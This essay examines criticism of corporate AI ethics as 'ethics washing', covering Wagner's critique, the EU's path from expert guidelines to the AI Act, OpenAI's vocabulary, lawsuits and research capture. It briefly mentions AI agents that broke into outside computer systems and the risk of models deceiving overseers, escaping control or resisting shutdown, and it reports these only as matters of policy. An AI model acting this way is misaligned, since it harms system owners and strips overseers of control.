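# Ethics washing and capture: critiques of corporate AI ethics and the replies to them

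## What ethics washing is, and Wagner's argument that ethics replaces law

Ethics washing is the use of the language or institutions of ethics to gain approval or deflect scrutiny without a matching change in conduct. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", a company's false show of concern for the environment, and became common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) around 2018. Critics apply it mainly to technology companies that publish ethical principles, set up ethics boards, hire ethicists or fund ethics research. They argue that these efforts make a company look acceptable to the public, its staff and lawmakers, and take the place of laws the company would have to obey. Defenders of ethics reply that moral inquiry is still valuable when companies misuse the word "ethics", and that people inside companies sometimes do change what those companies build.

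The companies' interest in ethics followed a run of scandals. In 2016 ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in US criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Ben Green (2021) writes that many people in the industry and in universities blamed such harms on a lack of attention to ethics. His paper, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, surveys what companies, universities and governments then did about it.

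Much of the companies' response was in-house ethics, meaning ethics work that a company controls or pays for itself. Microsoft, Google and IBM published principles such as "AI should be socially beneficial". Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon created ethics teams or advisory boards. Companies also released toolkits to check software for unfairness, and Google and Accenture began selling ethics advice.

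The principles multiplied quickly. In one analysis of 36 prominent documents, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018, and a 2019 count found 84 sets of guidelines worldwide. Both counts include texts by governments and civil-society groups, so they measure general interest in principles, not just corporate activity. The 84 documents share a vocabulary of transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. None came from Africa or South America. Green worries that agreement at this level hides the disputes that started the discussion, since two organisations can both endorse fairness and still disagree about every case.

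### Wagner's argument

*Ethics as an escape from regulation*, a 2018 chapter by the technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner, was one of the earliest academic statements of the suspicion that ethics is used to avoid regulation. Wagner credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, gave in Cambridge in May 2018, and he applies it to government policy. He argues that when policymakers agree that something must be done about technology but cannot agree what, ethics looks like an easy policy to adopt. He writes that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'", where self-regulation means rules that an industry or company sets and enforces for itself, without legal compulsion.

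When a government accepts a company's ethical principles instead of legislating, people are left with a promise they can't enforce. A statute can let an injured person sue and an official impose a penalty, but a company's principles do neither. Wagner grants that an ethical framework can set a higher standard than the law, but argues that it also gives companies an opportunity to ignore the law.

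Wagner's corporate example is DeepMind, which had been at the centre of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, transferred without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting and blamed the British government for the transfer. The data came from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service, and in 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the law. The speaker had some basis for this defence, since the regulator did hold a public body responsible. But it does not answer Wagner's complaint that a person could call a company thoroughly ethical and treat the missing legal basis as someone else's problem. The anecdote is weak evidence, because it is one employee's remark retold by a critic.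 It illustrates how talk of ethics can accompany a breach of law, but it does not show that the talk spared DeepMind any penalty.

Wagner sees the same drift away from the state in international policy. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion body, cannot carry out anything its participants agree on. Microsoft proposed an international agency to identify who was behind cyberattacks, with a comparatively minor role for states, and the research organisation RAND proposed one that would exclude states completely.

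Wagner's longest example is the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2018 it announced that it would develop AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a statement by its own advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Wagner finds this baffling and asks why the Commission, if it wants companies to respect the Charter, doesn't call for fundamental rights to be implemented in digital technologies. The advisers' principles also don't match the Charter. They cover human dignity, but they add sustainability and leave out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

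Wagner calls the result "potential fundamental rights". The Commission had threatened stricter rules for AI without specifying what would trigger them or what they would contain. Until it acted, nobody could claim these rights or go to court if a company violated them. Wagner expects that the Commission would act only after frequent, public violations. As he points out, this would absurdly give anyone who wanted the principles to become law a reason to break them often.

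Wagner also uses the term "ethics shopping", which means choosing, from many ethical frameworks, the one that constrains the chooser least. For instance, a firm that sells face recognition for use at demonstrations might prefer to measure its product against a list that omits freedom of assembly. Wagner takes the phrase from the Commission's advisers, who had warned that a patchwork of rules could lead to it.

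Wagner's reading of the Commission's plan is partly too strong, because no guideline could suspend the Charter, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Europeans also had enforceable rights against companies under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which Wagner praises. The phrase "potential fundamental rights" does fit harms by private developers that no statute yet covered. For those harms, the choice between a guideline and a law decides whether an injured person has a remedy. Wagner shows that officials and companies spoke of ethics where they could have spoken of law. He does not show that a law would otherwise have come sooner, since the chapter contains no comparison that could test this.

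### Six criteria, and a current code

Wagner still sees value in ethics. He begins by saying that the political fashion for it is unfair to people who think hard about ethical frameworks, and later says that law and ethics coexist and can both improve how people behave. He argues that the two should meet in the design of technology, where engineers who start from privacy, human rights or ethics end up with much the same practical advice. His chapter is therefore not an example of what Elettra Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls "ethics bashing", the dismissal of ethics as such because companies misuse the word.

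What Wagner wants is a way to tell serious frameworks from empty ones. "Thick" approaches, whether they speak of ethics or of human rights, meet at least six conditions, and "thin" ones do not:

1. External participation: early and regular engagement with everyone the technology concerns.
2. A mechanism for independent oversight from outside, which need not be public.
3. Transparent procedures that show why decision-makers decided as they did.
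4. A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing these values over others.
5. No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights.
6. A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner judged that both DeepMind's efforts and the Commission's guidelines fell short on many of these. A newer document is a better test because it is more concrete than most principles of the 2010s. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the behaviour of the AI models the company builds itself. Kathy Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, summarises its red lines, which neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction,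 or use deception to escape human oversight. They must accept correction and complete shutdown by authorised people.

The draft does fairly well on participation. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation and plans to revise it before using it to guide model development from 2027, so outsiders could comment before the code took effect. However, they commented on a finished draft, which is later than the "early" participation Wagner calls for. We don't know whom Microsoft consulted while writing the draft or whether it will hold another consultation.

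Oversight is the weak point. Gibson describes only control over the models, which only authorised people may correct or stop. Gibson mentions no outside body with the power to inspect whether Microsoft follows its own code, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has one in mind.

The draft's transparency rule requires Microsoft's models to make their reasoning visible and not conceal their actions. Wagner's condition concerns people's reasoning instead, such as who decided where to draw a red line, which alternatives they rejected and why. A company could run models whose reasoning is fully legible and still keep those deliberations private. It would partly meet Wagner's condition by publishing the comments it received and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

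The code looks thickest in its list of standards. A ban on writing exploit code is specific enough for an outsider to catch a violation, unlike "AI should be socially beneficial". The code also gives a reason for its standards. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), who liked what he had read of the document, quotes its opening premise that "people matter more than AI", and the rules on shutdown and oversight follow readily from that premise. But the list isn't guaranteed to be stable, because Microsoft wrote it and can rewrite it.

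The code's red lines protect people, but they are instructions for software, and a voluntary code does not by itself give an injured person a legal claim. Whether the code substitutes for people's rights depends less on its wording than on what Microsoft does with it after publication. The code would fail Wagner's condition if Microsoft's lobbyists cited it as a reason why a legislature need not act, but would pass if they supported a statute with the same content. This is hard to judge from outside because most lobbying happens out of sight.

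The draft ranks the code above users' wishes and anything a model reads on a web page, but Gibson's summary does not cover where a statute or a court order ranks. The code could conflict with either. A state agency might lawfully want exploit code to test its own defences, in which case the red line would be stricter than the law. A court might also order Microsoft to alter a model, and it is unclear whether the judge would count as an authorised person.

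Microsoft's investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition firm, is a further reason for caution. Green recalls that Microsoft invested after publishing AI principles and promising not to deploy face recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms. Green describes AnyVision as supporting military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Lawyers who audited the firm for Microsoft later found that its technology did not power a mass-surveillance programme there, and Microsoft sold its stake in 2020. A code for the behaviour of models would not have applied to the decision to invest.

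### Does ethics washing require intent?

Wagner's chapter comes closest to defining ethics washing in its closing complaint about ethics as an alternative to regulation or a substitute for rights, which describes the effect of ethics on law but not the motives behind it. Green gives an explicit definition that includes motives: companies use ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and escape rules that would force "substantive concessions" on them.

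Green bases this conclusion on a list of things that ethics programmes fail to change. The principles are too abstract to guide action, and nobody enforces them. Company ethics boards cannot veto a project, and the professional societies for computing, unlike those in medicine, have little power over members who break their codes. The programmes concentrate on the choices of individual engineers, who seldom control strategy, and overlook business models that depend on collecting data about everyone. Companies also adapt ethics to their own interests once they adopt it. Green cites an ethnography of ethics staff in Silicon Valley, which found that showing how seriously a company took ethics mattered more than making real changes to a product. One senior researcher in the study said that colleagues would skip any ethics process they saw as a worthless obstacle "because they do not have to".

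Green infers from these failures that the defects "might be features rather than bugs". The inference is plausible, and the ethnographers did hear people at industry events describe ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. But a programme can be ineffective for more ordinary reasons, such as a small budget or managers who never thought about enforcement. Green also acknowledges that some people inside these companies want meaningful change.

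Philosophers and social scientists who study ethics washing in universities use the term in more than one sense. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe it as invoking principles "without any real intention of taking them seriously", and elsewhere as the purposeful use of a research partnership to divert attention from a sponsor's problem. Yet they also define it by its result, as a process in which the ethicist's conclusions will not significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology. They add that the researcher involved may be unable to see it happening, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on intent unless the intent is someone else's.

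Three invented firms show how far these definitions come apart.

A company that expects a hostile parliamentary hearing might pay an agency to write ten ethics principles, yet change none of its products, and parliament might pass its bill anyway. Under any definition based on purpose, this is ethics washing. Judged by Wagner's concern that ethics replaces law, it is harmless because the bill passed. The case is most naturally described as a failed attempt, since the principles didn't stop the bill.

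Another company might employ five conscientious ethicists who review every product but have no power to stop any. Product heads read the reviews and launch on schedule, and the annual report carries a photograph of the team. The manager who hired the ethicists meant well, and perhaps nobody at the company intends to deceive anyone. Yet the public wrongly believes that the ethicists are restraining the company. If ethics washing is defined as requiring intent to deceive, this company is not doing it, although it misleads people more effectively than the one with the ten principles.

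The last company sets up an ethics board only because its directors fear lawsuits and new legislation, which is the motive Green names. The board has a binding veto and uses it to cancel a profitable system for reading schoolchildren's emotions. Green's definition of ethics washing also requires that a company make no real concessions, and this company has made one, so the charge does not hold. Wagner's objection may still apply. If legislators drop a bill on emotion recognition because the industry seems to be behaving well, a competitor without a board can sell the same system to the same schools, and the children's parents cannot sue anyone.

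The case of the powerless team is the strongest reason for leaving intent out of the definition. Intent is also the hardest part for outsiders to observe, whereas they can often compare what a company takes credit for with what it has changed. But a definition based on effect could label every honest programme that fails as ethics washing, even one in its first year. The fair test is what the company still claims once it knows that its ethicists' advice changes nothing. A company that admitted this in its annual report would not be ethics washing. Intent still matters for assigning blame and for predicting what a company will do, since one that wants only the appearance of ethics will presumably give up the substance as soon as it becomes expensive.

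The example of the vetoed product also separates two complaints that the phrase "ethics washing" tends to combine: that ethics can be empty, and that even real ethics can take a place that belongs to law. A stronger board resolves the first complaint but not the second, because only a general rule can bind a competitor. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, a 2021 paper by Wagner and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, treats ethics and law as capable of supporting each other. In the invented case, a statute could require every seller of emotion-recognition software to have an independent board with a veto and to publish the board's decisions. The board would then have legal backing and could still refuse products that the statute's drafters had not foreseen.

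## Whether voluntary ethics holds off regulation

Wagner's suspicion that companies use ethics to escape regulation depends on three claims:

1. Companies adopt ethics partly so that lawmakers and the public will see it.
2. People who see it become less inclined to demand a law.
3. Without it, a law would have come sooner or gone further, and would have protected people better.

Three claims need separate evidence: that a company meant its ethics programme to prevent a law, that the programme persuaded people, and that it prevented the law. A leaked memo about the company's motives wouldn't prove the last claim, because the programme may have persuaded nobody, or won over many voters without changing a single legislator's vote. The absence of a law wouldn't prove it either, because a legislature may fail to act for unrelated reasons, such as a divided parliament or fear of losing investment.

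### Why companies talk about ethics

Some people who worked on AI ethics alongside companies say the work was meant to avoid legislation. Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued in a 2019 article that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Green recalls that the article divided the field. Some readers thought Ochigame had overlooked the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Others, who did that kind of work, agreed with the article and said they didn't call their work "ethical AI".

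Companies also have reasons to look ethical that have little to do with lawmakers. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have told investors that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies that face both regulators and boycotts. Companies in the model restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott even when no regulator is active. A company may therefore want the public to notice its ethics because it is thinking of its customers.

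Companies' public statements are easier to study than their motives. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined how OpenAI wrote about ethics between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of its website and searched 180 research publications for the word "ethics" and its variants. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases by meaning and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

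Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics", and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word in the text. The table shows how many times four of the concepts appeared on the website in selected years.

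| Concept | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they have identified "significant ethics washing", but word counts cannot establish that, and they leave comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct to future research. OpenAI also hardly ever mentions ethics, which makes it an odd example of a company hiding behind it. The numbers fit better with the idea that OpenAI now uses "safety" in public the way other companies used "ethics" around 2018. Part of the rise after 2021 may reflect a larger number of articles, although that cannot explain why mentions of safety outnumbered mentions of ethics by almost a hundred to one in 2024.

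The study's most useful finding about motive is that the word "ethics" or a variant appeared in 31 of the 180 research publications (17.2%), over four times the rate on the website. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. If the company had used the language of ethics mainly to placate politicians and voters, one would expect it to appear more often on the website than in the research. OpenAI may have used the language of safety for that purpose instead, but the counts cannot show whom it hoped to persuade or of what.

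### Whether self-regulation weakens the demand for law

There is better evidence that voluntary measures reduce support for regulation, but it comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. The researchers reached the activists through Audubon, an American bird-conservation society. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

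In a later summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that companies may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that citizens, activists and politicians see no need for burdensome rules. The responses of activists and officials matter most here, because one might expect activists to see through a modest gesture, and officials are directly involved in making the rules.

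A loss of support for regulation isn't always harmful. In Egorov and Harstad's model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that voluntary programmes can be cheaper than government rules, but that their benefits may be smaller and depend on the company's effort being genuine. They also note that scholars had rarely asked whether private rules change what voters want, with Malhotra and colleagues a notable exception, so the experimental case rests on few studies.

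No equivalent experiment on AI seems to have been published. Researchers could give one group a company's AI principles, a second group a description of an ethics board with a veto, and a control group neither, then ask everyone whether they supported a particular bill, such as a licensing scheme for face recognition. Lower support among those who read only the principles than in the control group would be strong evidence for the critics, because it would show that words alone can weaken the demand for law.

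Until someone runs such a test, the environmental result is a reason to take the critics' claim seriously, but the size of the effect could easily differ for AI. People in an experiment learn about the programme from the researchers, whereas most voters never read a company's AI principles, and they also hear from journalists and campaigners who dispute what the company says. On the other hand, voters may trust the company more if they find a claim about an algorithm harder to check than one about a polluted river. The finding about whole industries suggests that a joint pledge by all the leading AI companies would discourage legislation more than a code from one of them, such as Microsoft's.

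AI companies also differ from the firms in the experiments because their leaders often alarm the public, whereas voluntary environmental programmes reassure it. An executive who says that AI might destroy humanity probably makes people want more regulation, and some chief executives have supported slowing development, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The frequent appearance of the word "risk" on OpenAI's website therefore does not fit well with the view that companies talk about risk to calm people down.

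Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, thinks that companies can warn of AI's dangers while resisting regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks that use AI. They asked for government investment and cooperation to protect hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards in the meantime. Such a warning may increase demand for government action while steering it towards spending and away from limits on the companies.

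### How the EU moved from guidelines to law

The European Union wrote ethics guidelines for AI before it passed a law, so its history is a test of whether the guidelines delayed the law. Wagner had criticised the plan for these guidelines, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) wrote. The European Commission appointed the group in 2018. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta include lobbying associations and count 26 industry representatives, half the group. They and Green both count only four ethicists.

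One of the four was the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It uses "concerns" and "tensions" for issues that developers should weigh.

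Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also sat on the group and gave a similar account. She blamed the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, who declined to comment. Both witnesses were on the losing side, but their accounts agree and the change in wording is on record. Industry did not make every cut. Metzinger had also helped write a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems escaping human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote.

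In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition is narrower than the common one because it covers only debates meant to obstruct regulation. In the same slides, Metzinger called the guidelines "an excellent first step" and much better than anything in China or the United States. In an op-ed the next month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger was "not proud" of the compromise but still thought it the best text in the world on the subject. Metzinger also predicted that only the next Commission, due to start work later that year, could realistically draw convincing red lines.

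The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, in 2021. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans uses it classes as "unacceptable". It became law in 2024, and the bans took effect in February 2025. The ban on social scoring closely matches one of the deleted red lines. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. A separate rule requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses. The industry members who removed the red lines from the guidelines therefore didn't keep most of them out of the law.

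There is one piece of direct evidence that the ethics guidelines postponed the law. The AI HLEG was also supposed to advise on legislation, but its discussion of laws stopped in November 2018, when members feared that the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta observe that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The group still delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019, so the interruption lasted about half a year. The EU institutions' negotiations over the Commission's proposal then took more than three years and had nothing to do with the guidelines.

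There is more evidence that the guidelines helped prepare the law. They list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and according to the European Commission, the group followed them with 33 policy recommendations. One of these was a ban on AI-based scoring of people, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), though many of the others only asked for further study. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines and repeats the seven requirements. Several, including human oversight and good data governance, became duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

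The guidelines may still have mattered less than politics. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking election as head of the Commission, and might have done so without the guidelines. When the new Commission published a policy paper in February 2020, two ethicists from the AI HLEG complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The guidelines look more like a rough draft of the law than a substitute for it. This judgement rests on dates and shared content, because we can't observe what Europe would have done without the guidelines.

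Even if the guidelines had delayed European law by a year or two, an earlier law might not have protected people better. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. A law finished in 2020 would probably have missed these models altogether. But a delay also leaves people without a remedy in the meantime, and a better law in 2024 does not help those who were wrongly scored or identified in 2020.

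In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The Act will not take full effect until 2028. However, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and fine companies that break them.

Commentators disagree about whether this dilutes the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes largely cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only given itself more time. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy researcher Philip Haynes points out that the amendments also restrict harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. The high-risk duties remain in the Act,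 but people who apply for jobs or loans must wait longer to be protected by them.

According to Raposo, officials justified the delay by citing "simplification", "burden reduction" and the protection of Europe's competitiveness. Nobody needed to argue that companies were already behaving ethically. Opponents of regulation have several arguments available, so it is harder to credit voluntary ethics with any particular delay, and the companies' lobbying may have mattered more.

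### The United States, with the same companies and fewer laws

American policy is closer to what the critics fear. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, though he is somewhat open to further safeguards, and Congress has not regulated the technology. Swenson adds that this may change now that the Democrats have won back control of Congress. Trump wants rapid development to stay ahead of China, so here too companies' ethics have not been the main argument against a law. But the government can cite self-regulation while it pursues that other goal.

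Some states have acted on their own, with uneven results. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and penalises them if they don't follow it. Several companies had already published such plans voluntarily, which gave legislators a model. In Illinois, officials postponed a hearing in June 2026 on proposed notice rules, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The federal government has tried to restrain the states. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, according to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center. The next month, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

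Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell their products and publish the same principles in both the European Union and the United States. The EU passed a comprehensive AI law anyway, so voluntary ethics cannot be enough on its own to prevent one. It may still help prevent one where a government is already reluctant to legislate. Comparing the EU with the United States can't show whether it does, because they also differ in their courts, their political parties and the importance of AI companies to their economies.

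### Using companies' words against them

Defenders of public commitments reply that a statement made for show can still bind or embarrass the company that made it. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are trying to put this into practice in a suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to halt unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

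*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other plaintiffs, bases much of its introduction on AI companies' own statements. It quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs use these warnings, along with recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous and have no reliable way to control them.

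These statements are mostly warnings, which makes the suit an imperfect test of ethical commitments. A warning can help prove that a company knew about a danger, while a broken promise could support a claim that it misled the public. Florida's case against OpenAI is closer to the second kind. In June 2026 the state's Attorney General sued the company under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly. If courts accept such claims, a company that advertises safety it doesn't provide would face legal liability as well as a bad reputation.

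But both suits depend on statutes that legislators had already passed. Without them, the plaintiffs could quote Altman publicly but could not ask a judge to act on his words. The reply therefore best supports having both public commitments and laws that let courts act on them, and gives little support to replacing law with commitments.

The tactic could also backfire. Lawyers who read the complaint may advise executives to make fewer promises and say less about danger, which would leave the public worse informed. The law can limit this, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks to investors. The plaintiffs quote one such disclosure from November 2026, when Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

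## How companies may capture their critics and their regulators

Companies can also weaken criticism by funding, hiring or helping potential critics, and they can court regulators in similar ways. Critics often conflate these practices with ethics washing, but each requires different evidence to establish.

Ethics washing concerns how ethical a firm appears. A firm that advertises its hiring software as "fair by design" without ever testing it is ethics washing, even if it pays no researchers and has to obey a strict law.

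Research capture occurs when academic critics depend on an industry for funding, jobs or access, which lets the industry steer what they study and say. For example, a university laboratory that relies on a company's private data might drop a question about child users to keep its access. The company would have captured that research even if it never mentioned ethics in public and no legislator knew of the laboratory.

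Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without anyone talking about ethics or consulting an academic. For example, safety inspectors might waive tests because they hope to work for the firms they inspect.

Companies that capture their critics can also influence their regulators. If companies fund most of the research on a question, officials who consult the researchers may get much the same advice as the companies would give them.

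### Ethics as a product

Thao Phan, Jake Goldenfein, Monique Mann and Declan Kuch set out a detailed theory of research capture in a 2021 article in *Science as Culture* and developed it in the introduction to a book they edited the following year. They call the system an "economy of virtue", and their argument has four steps.

*Economies of Virtue* (Day, 2022) summarises a reading group's discussion of an article that starts from the claim that technology companies have turned ethics into a form of capital. The summary quotes the article's description of ethics as "a transactional object external to the organisation". In other words, a company can acquire ethics from outside without changing how it works.

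Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* treats university laboratories as suppliers of ethics research and technology companies as its main buyers. The benefit to the companies depends on the independence of respected scholars. A company that praises its own ethics convinces few people, but a professor who works with it and remains free to criticise it makes it look trustworthy.

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) describes what researchers, universities and companies each get from their exchange. Researchers can use their publications to win grants or jobs in industry. Universities gain money, prestige and evidence of "impact", and companies gain a better reputation. Much of this exchange happens at conferences such as FAccT, the leading academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. According to Parviainen, a company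 that gave FAccT $75,000 in 2023 could have its logo displayed at the venue and its name mentioned in the opening and closing remarks.

In the last step of the argument, which the book states most directly, ethics products keep their value only by having "limited 'ethical effects'". A company buys ethics research partly to protect its business. If acting on the research meant giving up a profitable product, the reputation would no longer be worth the price, and the company would stop paying.

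This theory does not require anyone to be corrupt, and Phan and colleagues apply it to themselves. Their book grew out of a workshop grant of A$9,000 from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, which is funded mostly by the government and its own fellows. They admit that they needed to attract funding and knew that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". They write that the grant was most valuable for its prestige, which allowed them to ask other people for their time. Since no technology company paid for the workshop, their account is evidence of career pressure in universities, not of corporate influence.

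### Google's dismissal of its ethics researchers

Phan and colleagues illustrate the last step with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from their training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

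The case fits the theory well, because language models were already important to Google's search engine. But Google gave other reasons, saying that the paper ignored relevant research, that Gebru had sent colleagues an email inappropriate for a manager, and that Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. Outsiders can't tell how Google would have treated the same paper if its authors had been on better terms with their managers.

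Gebru's earlier career is harder to reconcile with the last step. In 2018, while working at Microsoft Research, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM improved their products in response, and the research made Gebru more attractive to Google, which hired her later that year.

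Companies therefore seem to value ethics research that changes their products, provided that the changes are cheap or make the products easier to sell. Phan and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the rewards disappear once research "fundamentally challenges business models". But one famous dismissal can't show how often that happens, since nobody counts the critical papers that companies allow. A better test would be to compare, among all the papers that a company's researchers submit for internal approval, how often managers block those that criticise its main products and how often they block the rest.

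FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 over the dismissals, which shows that those said to lend companies a good reputation can also withhold it. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* also reported calls for whistleblower protection for AI ethics researchers. Such a law would help employees like Gebru, but it probably wouldn't help a professor whose grant a company quietly fails to renew.

Employees can also be critics of their company. *The Internal Effects of Corporate 'Tech Ethics'* (Kim, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 technology professionals in the United States. Technology professionals, unlike doctors or lawyers, have no established professional ethics, and Kim argues that their employers' programmes are a primary source of formal ethical guidance. If so, some employees will judge their company by standards it wrote itself.

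### An insider's account

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, Ochigame's 2019 article in The Intercept, describes more closely how academics can lend their reputations to an industry. Ochigame spent 14 months in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group under Joichi Ito, then the lab's director. The lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and opened to universities and charities.

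In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of software that helps courts decide whom to jail before trial. The draft described the software's flaws as technical problems that better data could solve, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether. One colleague wrote that nonprofits had no power in the Partnership but made it look legitimate by being members. Ito privately agreed that the industry group would "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame's group urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the laboratory stayed.

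The emails are good evidence that academics were associated with a statement they couldn't control, because the participants wrote them at the time. They are weaker evidence that companies wrote the statement for profit, because, as Ochigame concedes, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold software for pretrial decisions. The staff also revised the statement after the criticism, and the final version noted that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

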